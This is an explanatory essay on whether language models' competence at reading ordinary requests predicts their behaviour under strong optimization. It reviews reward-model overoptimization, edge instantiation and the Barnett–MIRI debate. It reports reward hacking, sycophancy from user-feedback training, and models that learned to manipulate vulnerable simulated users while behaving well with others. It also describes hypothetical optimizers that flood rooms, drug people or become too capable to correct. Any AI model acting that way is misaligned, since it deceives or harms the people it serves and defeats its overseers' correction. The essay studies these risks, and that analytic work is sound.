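# Does understanding intent in ordinary requests predict behavior under strong optimization?

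## What is being asked, and the background it needs

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text, and increasingly take actions, in response to requests in ordinary language. People rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks for a short summary of a contract expects it to be accurate and to mention the penalty clause, and a current model will usually produce such a summary without being told either requirement. Ordinary-case intent understanding is the ability to correctly work out what a person means by a familiar kind of request and act on it.

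An older worry in AI safety is that a machine searching an enormous number of options for the one that scores highest, on a score meant to represent what people want, may select an option that scores well only because the score is wrong there. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme case that people would not recognize as what they asked for. Some writers think the everyday competence of language models answers this worry. Others reply that competence on familiar requests is weak evidence about which option a very long search would select.

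### One request, two ways of answering it

A shop uses a language model for customer support and instructs it to write replies that leave customers satisfied. A customer writes that her parcel is ten days late and she needs it by Friday. The model apologizes, tells her that the parcel has been in a depot since Monday, says that it may not arrive by Friday, and offers her a refund if she would rather not wait. Nobody told the model that the reply had to be true or that it should not give away the shop's stock to cheer her up, but it treated both as implied by the instruction.

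Now the shop trains a second model to predict, from a message and a reply, the satisfaction rating that the customer will leave. For each message, the first model writes a million candidate replies, and the shop sends the one with the highest predicted rating. That reply might be a slightly warmer version of the sensible one. It might also promise delivery tomorrow, which raises the rating because the customer leaves it today, before learning whether the promise is kept. Or it might contain a phrase that happened to accompany high ratings in the shop's records. The shop can also optimize for predicted ratings through training, by adjusting the writing model over many thousands of steps so that highly rated replies become more likely. It then doesn't generate a million candidates per message, but training still strengthens whatever habits score well.

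The question is whether the good sense of the first reply lets us predict much about the highest-scoring reply found in a search, or about the replies a model gives after long training. These settings differ in optimization pressure, which is how hard a process selects for a high score, either by searching more options or by training longer.

### How a model comes to follow intent

Developers build these models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of human writing. The model begins to grasp human purposes at this stage, because predicting how a complaint or a refund notice continues requires some idea of what the writer wants. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Expanding on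 what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI as saying it does this with "a broad set of ideal responses written by humans".

Up to this point, the model has learned by imitating demonstrations that people wrote. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not any person has ever written anything like them. This is why the worry about search is about the score.

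The model whose outputs or actions the process optimizes is the policy. The score usually comes from a reward model, a model that developers train on human or AI preferences. In the common arrangement, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. That number is the proxy reward. The standard it is meant to stand for is the gold reward. In the shop, the predicted rating is the proxy, and the gold reward is whether the customer was in fact well served. (Her actual rating lies somewhere between the two.)

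Gold reward is hard to measure because people must judge each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They could then measure both gold and proxy reward as they increased optimization pressure. Gold reward rose at first, then fell while proxy reward kept rising, which is known as overoptimization.

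They applied the pressure in two ways, which match the shop's two methods. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone: it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Even so, the answers that reach the customer no longer follow the policy's usual habits, and KL divergence measures how far they have moved. Take an answer from the optimized process, divide its probability under that process by its probability under the starting policy, and take the logarithm. The average of this quantity over the optimized answers is the KL divergence, in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for logarithms to base 2. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling Gao and colleagues use the formula

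KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-4 sampling gives a KL distance of about 0.6 nats, best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and best of 60,000, the most they tried, gives 10. The shop's million candidates would give 12.8. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many candidates. In their runs, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to get the same effect, good or bad, so KL can be used to compare optimization pressure within one method but is a poor guide across methods.

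### Satisfaction scores in use

Meta has run something close to the shop's experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart (a "Love" reaction), which only about 0.1% of replies receive. The model's average score closely tracked the real rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95, across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimized for hearts.

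They then added the heart predictor to the policy's training, which already used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Giving the predictor a weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight went up. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Real users did leave more hearts, so the predictor still tracked them. The problem was that hearts were a weak measure of a good answer, and the correlation of 0.95 did not test how well they measured it.

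OpenAI had a related public failure. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

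In statistical terms, these cases all involve a change in distribution. A reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and answers, and the policy optimized against it produces another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate prediction on the first does not guarantee good behavior on the second. A policy that gets a high score in a way the people who set the task did not want is usually said to be reward hacking. Reward hacking may not show up in average behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of these users were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, so a check on a handful of typical users could easily have found nothing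 wrong.

### How well current models read requests

Single remarks are the easiest case. "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window, and linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller ones often interpret remarks literally. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a formal standard under which a model understands intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different intents produce different ones. This standard measures consistency, so a model could meet it while misreading every request, as long as it misread requests with the same intent in the same way and requests with different intents differently.

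τ-bench tests customer-service agents with a simulated customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight, and a database that holds the true state of the bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists misunderstanding what the customer wants among the failures on such tasks. Those failures have become uncommon on the familiar versions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 0.82 to 0.94 on airline, retail and telecom tasks in a verified edition of the successor test, τ²-Bench, with one exception among the pairings of agent and simulated customer. On harder tasks generated for the same paper, the scores dropped to between 0.28 and 0.61. The new tasks require more varied sequences of actions, so part of the drop may come from difficulty carrying out requests rather than understanding them.

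Records of real use similarly show good results overall but frequent friction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and AI coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, a lenient threshold, and human raters put 88 of a sample of 100 above it. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Some of the pushback concerned plain bugs, and the programmers had all opted in to public logging, so these figures don't directly measure how often agents misunderstand users.

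Performance falls when the request leaves out something important. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants over long series of tasks for five simulated users, each with habits and preferences that the opening request does not mention. GPT-5.4 handled 67.0% of these hidden intents before the user had to volunteer them, and Claude Opus 4.6 handled 65.5%. The count includes cases where the assistant asked a well-aimed question, as a good human assistant often would.

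In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) did not let the assistant ask questions. Their 205 scenarios use the functions of an iPhone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud, which works properly only if the assistant also switches the sound to mono and centers the balance. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and met 72.7% of the requirements in the average scenario. The 48.3% comes from requests picked for being tricky, because the authors kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed. The rate on everyday requests must be higher.

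Programming tasks allow a cleaner comparison, since researchers can give a model the same task with full or partial instructions. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user reveal the requirements gradually. This roughly halved the share of tasks that the strongest models solved, although the models recovered most of what the user wanted.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, went further by testing agents on requests from users who don't know part of what the task requires. In their main example, a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through, so an agent that follows the request charges customers twice. Success meant meeting all five requirements of a task. With complete instructions, eight leading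 models succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks. When the opening instruction covered at most two of the requirements, their first-attempt success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points; GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. Telling the agents to treat the user's words as evidence about the goal, and not as the whole specification, raised that share by 16 to 34 points.

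In an audit of 100 failed attempts, Liu and colleagues traced 72 to mishandled evidence. For example, an agent would run a test whose output showed the problem and then leave the code unchanged, or it would replace a rule in the project's documents with one of its own. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter likewise found that assistants acted before investigating. More care would often have prevented these oversights. The worry about optimization concerns a different failure, in which searching harder turns up the bad option. None of these tests can detect that failure, because none involves searching thousands of answers for the highest-scoring one. They do show that assistants understand intent in ordinary cases, well on familiar requests and much less well when the user has left the important part unsaid.

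### Where a notion of intent can sit

A learned notion of intent is whatever a trained system uses to distinguish outcomes people would want from those they would not. In the shop example, it could be in any of three places, and the search for a high score affects each differently.

One is a scoring model that the developer uses during training, such as Meta's heart predictor. It started from a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the policy it helped to train had 70 billion. The larger model may well have been better at judging how a loving farewell would strike someone who had asked for a recipe, but that judgment was not used to compute the reward. After training, the scoring model is no longer used, but the policy keeps the habits it learned from the scoring model's mistakes.

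Another is a judge that the system consults while it runs, as when the shop scores a million replies and sends the best. The judge can be a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model given instructions or a rubric for scoring outputs. An AI judge can use much of a language model's everyday understanding when scoring, but it also has to score reliably under a new search for every message. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats reward hacking at run time separately from reward hacking in training. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes loops in which a single model writes an answer, judges it and revises it, and can end up giving itself higher scores while drifting away from the task.

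The notion can also be part of the acting model's own judgment, with no separate score. An agent told to keep customers satisfied reads the records, judges what the shop would want, and acts on that judgment. It may do the first sensible thing and stop, so that its notion of satisfaction is never put under much optimization pressure.

Evidence about one of these places does not carry over to another without further argument. Tests of how well models interpret requests examine the acting model's judgment under little or no search. Gao and colleagues' curves come from optimizing heavily against separate scoring models of up to 3 billion parameters, which output a number and could not take a rubric as input. The good results from the first and the bad results from the second therefore differ in both the system tested and the amount of optimization pressure.

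## Edge instantiation: why the highest-scoring solution tends to be a strange one

People who worry about heavy optimization claim that a search for the highest score tends to end up where the score is wrong. This idea is called edge instantiation, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the risks of advanced AI. The fullest account is *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of problems in AI safety. Suppose a person has an outcome X in mind and gives a machine a scoring function F that seems to rate X highly. According to the page, the option with the highest F may lie at an extreme edge of what is possible, where people would consider it a very unnatural X, or not X at all. The page presents this as a hypothesis about advanced systems, along with a second hypothesis that most simple fixes will fail.

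In edge instantiation, a system can consider the ordinary outcome, give it a good score, and still choose a stranger one because it scores higher. This is different from misreading an instruction. If someone asks a colleague for the Smith file and gets the Smythe file, a clearer request would have prevented the mistake.

Ambiguity alone doesn't produce the effect either. Many outcomes fit almost any request, and a system that picked one at random would only occasionally pick an odd one. Suppose that 100 of the shop's million candidate replies falsely promise delivery tomorrow, and that all 100 get a higher predicted rating than any honest reply. A system that picked a reply at random would send a false promise to about one customer in 10,000, while a system that picked the highest-rated reply would send one to every customer.

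The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" is broader than edge instantiation and covers cases in which a machine meets its stated goal in a way that defeats its makers' intentions. In one of his examples, quoted in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), a machine given the goal "Make us smile" paralyzes people's facial muscles into constant smiles. A machine could do that without looking for the best plan, because it was the first plan that met the goal. Writers don't always distinguish the two terms. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses Bostrom's term for a machine that fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans, which is a version of the standard example of edge instantiation.

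### Smiling faces

The example began as a criticism of a proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making what they had learned the basic motive of much more intelligent machines. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that could reward it for the deaths of unhappy people. Yudkowsky focused on the smiles and argued that a very powerful machine trying to produce as many as possible would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

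With a fixed amount of matter, the number of smiles is the total amount divided by the amount in each smile. The machine therefore gets the most smiles by making each one the smallest size that its recognizer still classifies as a smile. Halving the height, width and depth of a solid smiling face allows eight times as many to be made from the same matter. Although the goal doesn't mention size, maximizing the number of smiles shrinks each one to the minimum.

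Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. This objection is an early form of the view that a system that understands people well would not make such mistakes.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that a machine acts on whatever rule its training produced, without checking that rule against what the programmers had hoped for. While the machine is weak, it can't fill the galaxy with tiny faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can, those smiles far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

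Yudkowsky later made the point about the rule more exact in *Magical Categories*. Suppose programmers label three training pictures as smiles and label pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as something else. One rule that fits these labels excludes molecular smiley faces, and another counts them as smiles. The pictures alone don't determine which rule the machine learns, because that depends on how it generalizes. The machine may easily distinguish a molecular face from a human one and still count both as smiles. This argument shows that the machine could learn the bad rule, but not that it is likely to. We would need experiments to find out how a well-trained recognizer would classify such objects.

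He also argued that a perfect recognizer would not be enough. Suppose the machine classified every facial expression as Hibbard would. While weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. With enough power, it would get far more by wiring faces into permanent smiles and copying them. The recognizer would still identify each smile correctly, but the mistake would be treating smiles as happiness. Meta made a milder version of this mistake when it optimized its chatbot for hearts.

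### The cauldron and its patches

Yudkowsky's other main example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace. In the crudest version, the score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

An obvious fix is to forbid the machine from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine then builds a second machine while moving only 50 kilograms. The second machine builds others, and together they flood the workplace. The rule limits only what the first machine moves, and the score still increases when other machines bring water.

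This pattern is called the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid the highest-scoring option, the new highest-scoring option is often the most similar one that their rule doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later post on the problem, points out that the forbidden behavior probably had a high score, since the system was attempting it. Similar behaviors are likely to share whatever made it score well.

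Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example, in which a machine's goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it considers researching a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans a separate system to administer the heroin. After another penalty, it plans to pay humans to do it, and after one more, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. When the programmers penalize that too, it goes back to helping people take out the garbage, and all seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to change its goal against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

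This problem arises only when a program searches through options too complicated to list and nobody has specified its goal exactly. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the center can check every square and confirm that only one counts as the center. Chess has far too many positions to check, but winning is exactly defined, so the designers of a chess program don't need an endless series of patches.

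A commenter on the page accepted most of this reasoning but doubted that it mattered. He thought that maximizing something while excluding a list of bad methods was so clearly unworkable that developers were unlikely to try it, and that sophisticated systems might not pursue explicitly represented goals at all. The page's author suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options, which he expected and the commenter did not. A language model developer who adds a penalty for flattery to a reward model faces a milder version of the same problem, since a learned penalty, unlike a list of forbidden drugs, can extend well beyond the examples in its training data.

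Another patch for the cauldron changes the score. The machine gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds nothing to the score. But success isn't certain, because a part might fail or someone might remove the water. A machine that maximizes its expected score, which here is the probability of success, will choose a plan that works 99.99% of the time over one that works 99.9% of the time. Building extra machines that keep refilling the cauldron could make that difference. The pass-or-fail score still rewards a higher probability of success, and there is nearly always something more the machine could do to raise it.

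The designers might then tell the machine to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Such a machine is called a satisficer because it looks for a plan that is good enough. Pouring in four buckets meets the threshold, but so does flooding the room, so the choice depends on how the machine generates plans. For example, if one of the procedures that suggest plans tries to minimize disk space, and the flooding plan takes less, the machine may consider that plan first and accept it. It might also accept a plan to build a second machine that maximizes the score, since that would meet the threshold too.

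The case against the satisficer is weaker than the case against the other patches. The weight limit and the pass-or-fail score fail whenever a more extreme plan scores higher, and it is easy to believe that one would. The satisficer fails only if some other part of the system favors the extreme plan. If its procedure for suggesting plans started with ordinary ones, it would fill the cauldron and stop. Yudkowsky thinks at least one stage of an advanced system will probably rank options and favor the top ones, but he gives only reasons, not measurements. Some researchers have tried to build in a preference for ordinary plans with quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the best one.

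A general penalty for large effects on the world would rule out the flood. Arbital notes that nobody had a formal definition of impact that captured the intuitive idea, and that some strange solutions don't have large effects anyway. A false delivery promise in one email, for example, would have very little effect.

### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general explanation for such cases in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. This doesn't always happen, because changing a variable that has no connection to the score doesn't improve the score. The system pushes a variable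 to an extreme when doing so frees something that can raise the score, as shrinking each smile frees matter for more smiles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a formal version. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources prevent all of them from rising together, and a machine's score depends on only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers score only ad revenue and engagement quality.

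Suppose the system starts with 1 point each of ad revenue and engagement and 7 points each of diversity and well-being. The table shows what happens as the system raises the score.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
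| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, the score and the total rise together, and designers who saw only this stretch would conclude that their score was a good one. After that, the total falls while the score keeps rising. The last 0.14-point gain in score comes with a loss of two points of diversity and well-being. The trade gets worse because the values are squared in the budget. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Cutting it from 1 to 0 frees one unit, which raises ad revenue only from 7 to 7.07.

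Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalizes the last row by showing that if the optimization settles on some state, every attribute outside the score is at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a scored attribute to get a higher score, so that state would not have the highest possible score.

This isn't always disastrous, and the total in the table ends at 14.14, only somewhat below where it began. It falls no further because negative diversity would use up the budget just as positive diversity does, so going below zero wouldn't raise the score. The second theorem gives the conditions for much greater harm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall very low. Then,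 for any level of total value, full optimization is guaranteed to end at or below that level if the attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for any method of optimization.

One remedy the paper considers is to hold the unscored attributes fixed, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. In the example, this would prevent any improvement, because the two sevens already use 98 of the 100 units. Another remedy is for people to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it uses. Ad revenue and engagement are the right things to score at the start, but the designers should stop at the second row. Revising the score works only if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them revise its goal.

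These theorems concern scores that omit something people value. A language model judging the same system would almost certainly consider diversity and well-being, since people write about both. It might give them too little weight, but that can be a much smaller problem. If the score gave them half their proper weight, the optimum would have a total value of about 19 out of a possible 20. A judge can do much more harm if it is accurate on nearly all options but badly wrong on a few that score very highly, like the false promises in the shop. Researchers call this failure extremal Goodhart when a proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values.

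### Few options, then many

A system can behave well for a long time just because it isn't yet able to do the bad things that would serve its goal. Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. A weak machine that values smiles has to produce them by making people happy in ordinary ways. If it later learns more or gains material power, something terrible may satisfy the same goal better. According to a related page, *context disaster*, people who expect alignment to be difficult think that if a system behaved well during development but not afterwards, our surprise should be around 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

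The same thing can happen when a search gets longer. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a false promise, and every false promise outscores every honest reply. With best-of-4 sampling, about one in 2,500 messages sent will contain a false promise. With best-of-1,000 sampling, about one in ten will, and with best-of-60,000, nearly all will. A developer who tested best-of-4 and deployed best-of-60,000 would be badly misled, even if the scoring method and the model writing the replies stayed the same.

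Yudkowsky concludes that developers who learn from experience with early systems may believe they have fixed the problem when they haven't. His hypothesis is hard to test on weak systems because both he and his critics expect them to behave well. Researchers can still test part of it by keeping the scoring function fixed and widening the search, as Gao and colleagues did with best-of-n sampling.

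### What the argument depends on

Edge instantiation occurs only if some step in the system selects strongly for a high score, the options include strange ones, and the system's notion of the goal is wrong about some option it can reach. Arbital supports the last condition with two premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system could pursue almost any goal, so capability alone doesn't make it pursue what people meant. The other is that human values are too complex for anyone to specify in full. If they were simple, designers could write them down exactly, and the highest-scoring option would be what people wanted.

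Each solution the page proposes addresses one of these conditions. Limited optimization removes the strong selection, and low-impact designs avoid many of the harmful options. "Full coverage" would give the system a goal that includes everything people care about, so it would have no reason to sacrifice any of it. The page describes this as a hard problem that nobody had solved. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing probably has a nearly complete notion of what people want. For full coverage to work, that notion must also be accurate about every option the search can reach, including options nobody has written about.

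## The argument from everyday competence, premise by premise

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks that language models come close to supplying an adequate notion of what people want. His 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* examines the views of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long described how hard it would be to give a machine the right goal. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that part of this problem was easier than they had suggested.

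He relied on the observations that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant instead of what he had literally said. He proposed asking a later model that handles images as well as text whether an outcome is good or bad, and using its answers as an adequate "human value function", a rule that gives a value to any outcome. By adequate he meant about as good as human judgment.

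This claim is stronger than saying that the model understands human values, because a machine could understand what people want and still lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 states its judgments in plain language when asked, so a developer can use them in building a system.

Barnett did not number his steps. For his observations to show that a powerful system could safely optimize a language model's verdicts, three premises have to hold:

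1. Language models can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and they give their verdicts openly.
2. Developers can make those verdicts the objective of an optimizer.
3. The verdicts remain accurate for the outcomes that the optimizer would select.

He concluded only that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than before, because one hard part of it had become easier. He did not claim that alignment as a whole was easy, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

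### Judging as well as an average person

Barnett was confident enough about this premise to offer a bet that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from others about as reliably as people do. One commenter disagreed and expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, where being right most of the time is far easier than reliably avoiding mistakes. Current assistants handle familiar requests well enough to support Barnett's view, though they still miss much of what users leave unsaid.

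Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong ability. In his example, Alice is in labor and the car that should take her to the hospital has a flat tire. He wrote that the hard part has always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that someone should call 911. In his view, a model could answer any number of such dilemmas as well as an average person and still fail to single out those concepts.

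Barnett replied that GPT-4 grasped much finer points of morality than this, and that if ordinary people can single out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name something that people can do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't single out these concepts either, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligent optimizer could use. Careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing to a process instead of describing its result. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for instance, would have a machine aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

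Soares predicted that a model trained only on text written up to 1990 would not invent such a proposal when asked what superintelligent machines should do, though he admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. His point about whose thinking the indirect goal refers to matters more here. One machine might aim at what careful people would conclude, and another at what a language model's imperfect picture of those people would conclude. The two could agree on every everyday question, but Soares expects subtle flaws in the model's picture of human reflection to compound, so that the machines pursue very different futures.

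Another commenter traced much of the disagreement to two meanings of "human values". The phrase can mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 can report, or what they would conclude after long deliberation and many new ideas, which it probably can't. Barnett agreed that a machine acting on its own authority over the whole future would need the second kind. But MIRI's researchers had themselves recommended starting with machines for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients, and he thought GPT-4 represented substantial progress toward those. Arbital had described even this narrower problem as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", so progress on it would be valuable.

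Soares's objection doesn't dispute the premise about average human judgment. He argues that average judgment isn't enough, and whether it is depends on how hard a system optimizes for it.

### Making the verdicts an objective

In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguished what a machine can predict from what it prefers. He wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent machine to predict something as simple as what a person will give a thumbs-up. A machine can predict that a customer would hate a lie and still lie to her if its goal doesn't depend on that prediction. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers must get all of it into the machine's preferences, using methods that are already shaky. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might well be part of the machine if anyone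 could build one, but they don't bring anyone much closer to building it.

Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instill than knowledge because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but a model with bad values may predict chemistry as well as one with good values. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that developers choose what training penalizes. If half the examples reward acting well, training penalizes bad behavior as much as it does false beliefs.

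Bensinger countered with the example of a machine whose builders want it to value diamonds. Suppose it comes to value calculating the digits of pi instead, and believes that making diamonds is the best way to calculate more digits. It will make diamonds throughout its training, so training has nothing to penalize.

Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that he had made no claim about this. He had distinguished finding a function that reflects human values from getting a machine to care about maximizing it, and his post concerned only finding the function.

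That answer works better for some designs than for others. When the shop's program scores a million replies with an AI judge and sends the best one, the judge only has to predict which replies people would approve of on reflection. It doesn't have to care about customers, because a few lines of ordinary code choose the reply. Yudkowsky's distinction matters little in this design, and a bad choice can only come from the judge's errors or a lack of good replies. The distinction matters again when developers use the same judge to train a policy, because the policy may acquire some other goal that happened to earn high scores.

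Bensinger also doubted that such a judge was much of an advance. One commenter had summarized Barnett's idea as a very short program that points to roughly human values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Bensinger replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Nobody thinks that would solve a large part of alignment, and phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't either.

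Others in the thread called this a bad analogy because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can work inside the system that needs its advice. Barnett later stressed that models give developers an explicit representation of human judgment that they can easily use as feedback in training. A person would certainly be much slower. At ten seconds per reply, rating the shop's million candidates for a single message would take one person almost four months without a break.

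But a judge that takes few enough resources to be useful can also be optimized against very heavily. If a random person rated all million replies, some of the bad ones would probably fool him, and if he liked one of those best, the shop would send it. Replacing the person with a language model makes this search practical, but it doesn't make the judgment any safer.

Bensinger's other objection was that the cauldron story is about the difficulty of ranking outcomes, not about language. The machine understands the word "fill", but it's hard to define any ranking whose top outcome is a full cauldron with no serious side effects, and no obvious patch fixes this.

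Barnett's proposal helps here. If a developer asks a language model to rank outcomes, it will put the flooded workplace near the bottom, which the crude score based on water alone did not do. It is harder to know which outcome the model will put at the very top. If the model's score rises with its confidence that the cauldron is full, a maximizer can still gain by taking elaborate precautions, as with the pass-or-fail score. One commenter imagined an optimist replying that people already train systems to do limited tasks and treat it as ordinary engineering, and MIRI predicting that this stops working once the systems make plans that people can't supervise.

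### Accuracy on the outcomes a search selects

Barnett mentions edge instantiation in one sentence of his post, as another big difficulty people foresaw in giving a machine the right function. The post contains no evidence that a model's verdicts stay accurate under heavy optimization.

The gap is easy to miss because he treats two descriptions of the function as equivalent: that it reflects ordinary people's judgments fairly accurately, and that it is "a utility function that can be optimized safely". A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. The shop's rating predictor could fit the first description and still fail the second, because it overrates the rare false promise. Good conversations with GPT-4 are evidence of agreement with ordinary judgment, but they are evidence of safety under optimization only if that agreement holds for the highest-scoring outcomes.

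In the comments, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he was proposing to use a language model's judgments as a reward model and train a more capable agent on them. Barnett said this was basically his proposal, and gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction for systems at about human level. He expected further problems with superintelligent systems, including "weird bugs" from optimizing a human-level specification of values to the extreme. He hoped that millions of well-aligned human-level systems would help solve these problems.

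So Barnett accepts premise 3 for moderate optimization and doubts it for extreme optimization. How much optimization a judge can withstand is an empirical question, and Gao and colleagues had already found that small reward models fail at levels well within developers' reach.

Kokotajlo was skeptical of the moderate version too. Suppose training succeeds and the agent now aims to produce whatever the reward model, operating normally, would score highly. If the agent then reads a paper containing a harmful or dishonest passage to which the reward model gives a very high score, it has a reason to output that passage, even if its training is over and the harm is obvious.

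The closest thing to a defense of premise 3 is in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of brief posts. Barnett argues that alignment, like many other properties of trained models, generalizes well, in the natural way one would expect from a person. He adds that evaluating an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to tell whether a system slightly smarter than themselves is doing something bad, and adjust its rewards during training. He grants that GPT-4's good behavior doesn't immediately imply that smarter systems will be easy to align.

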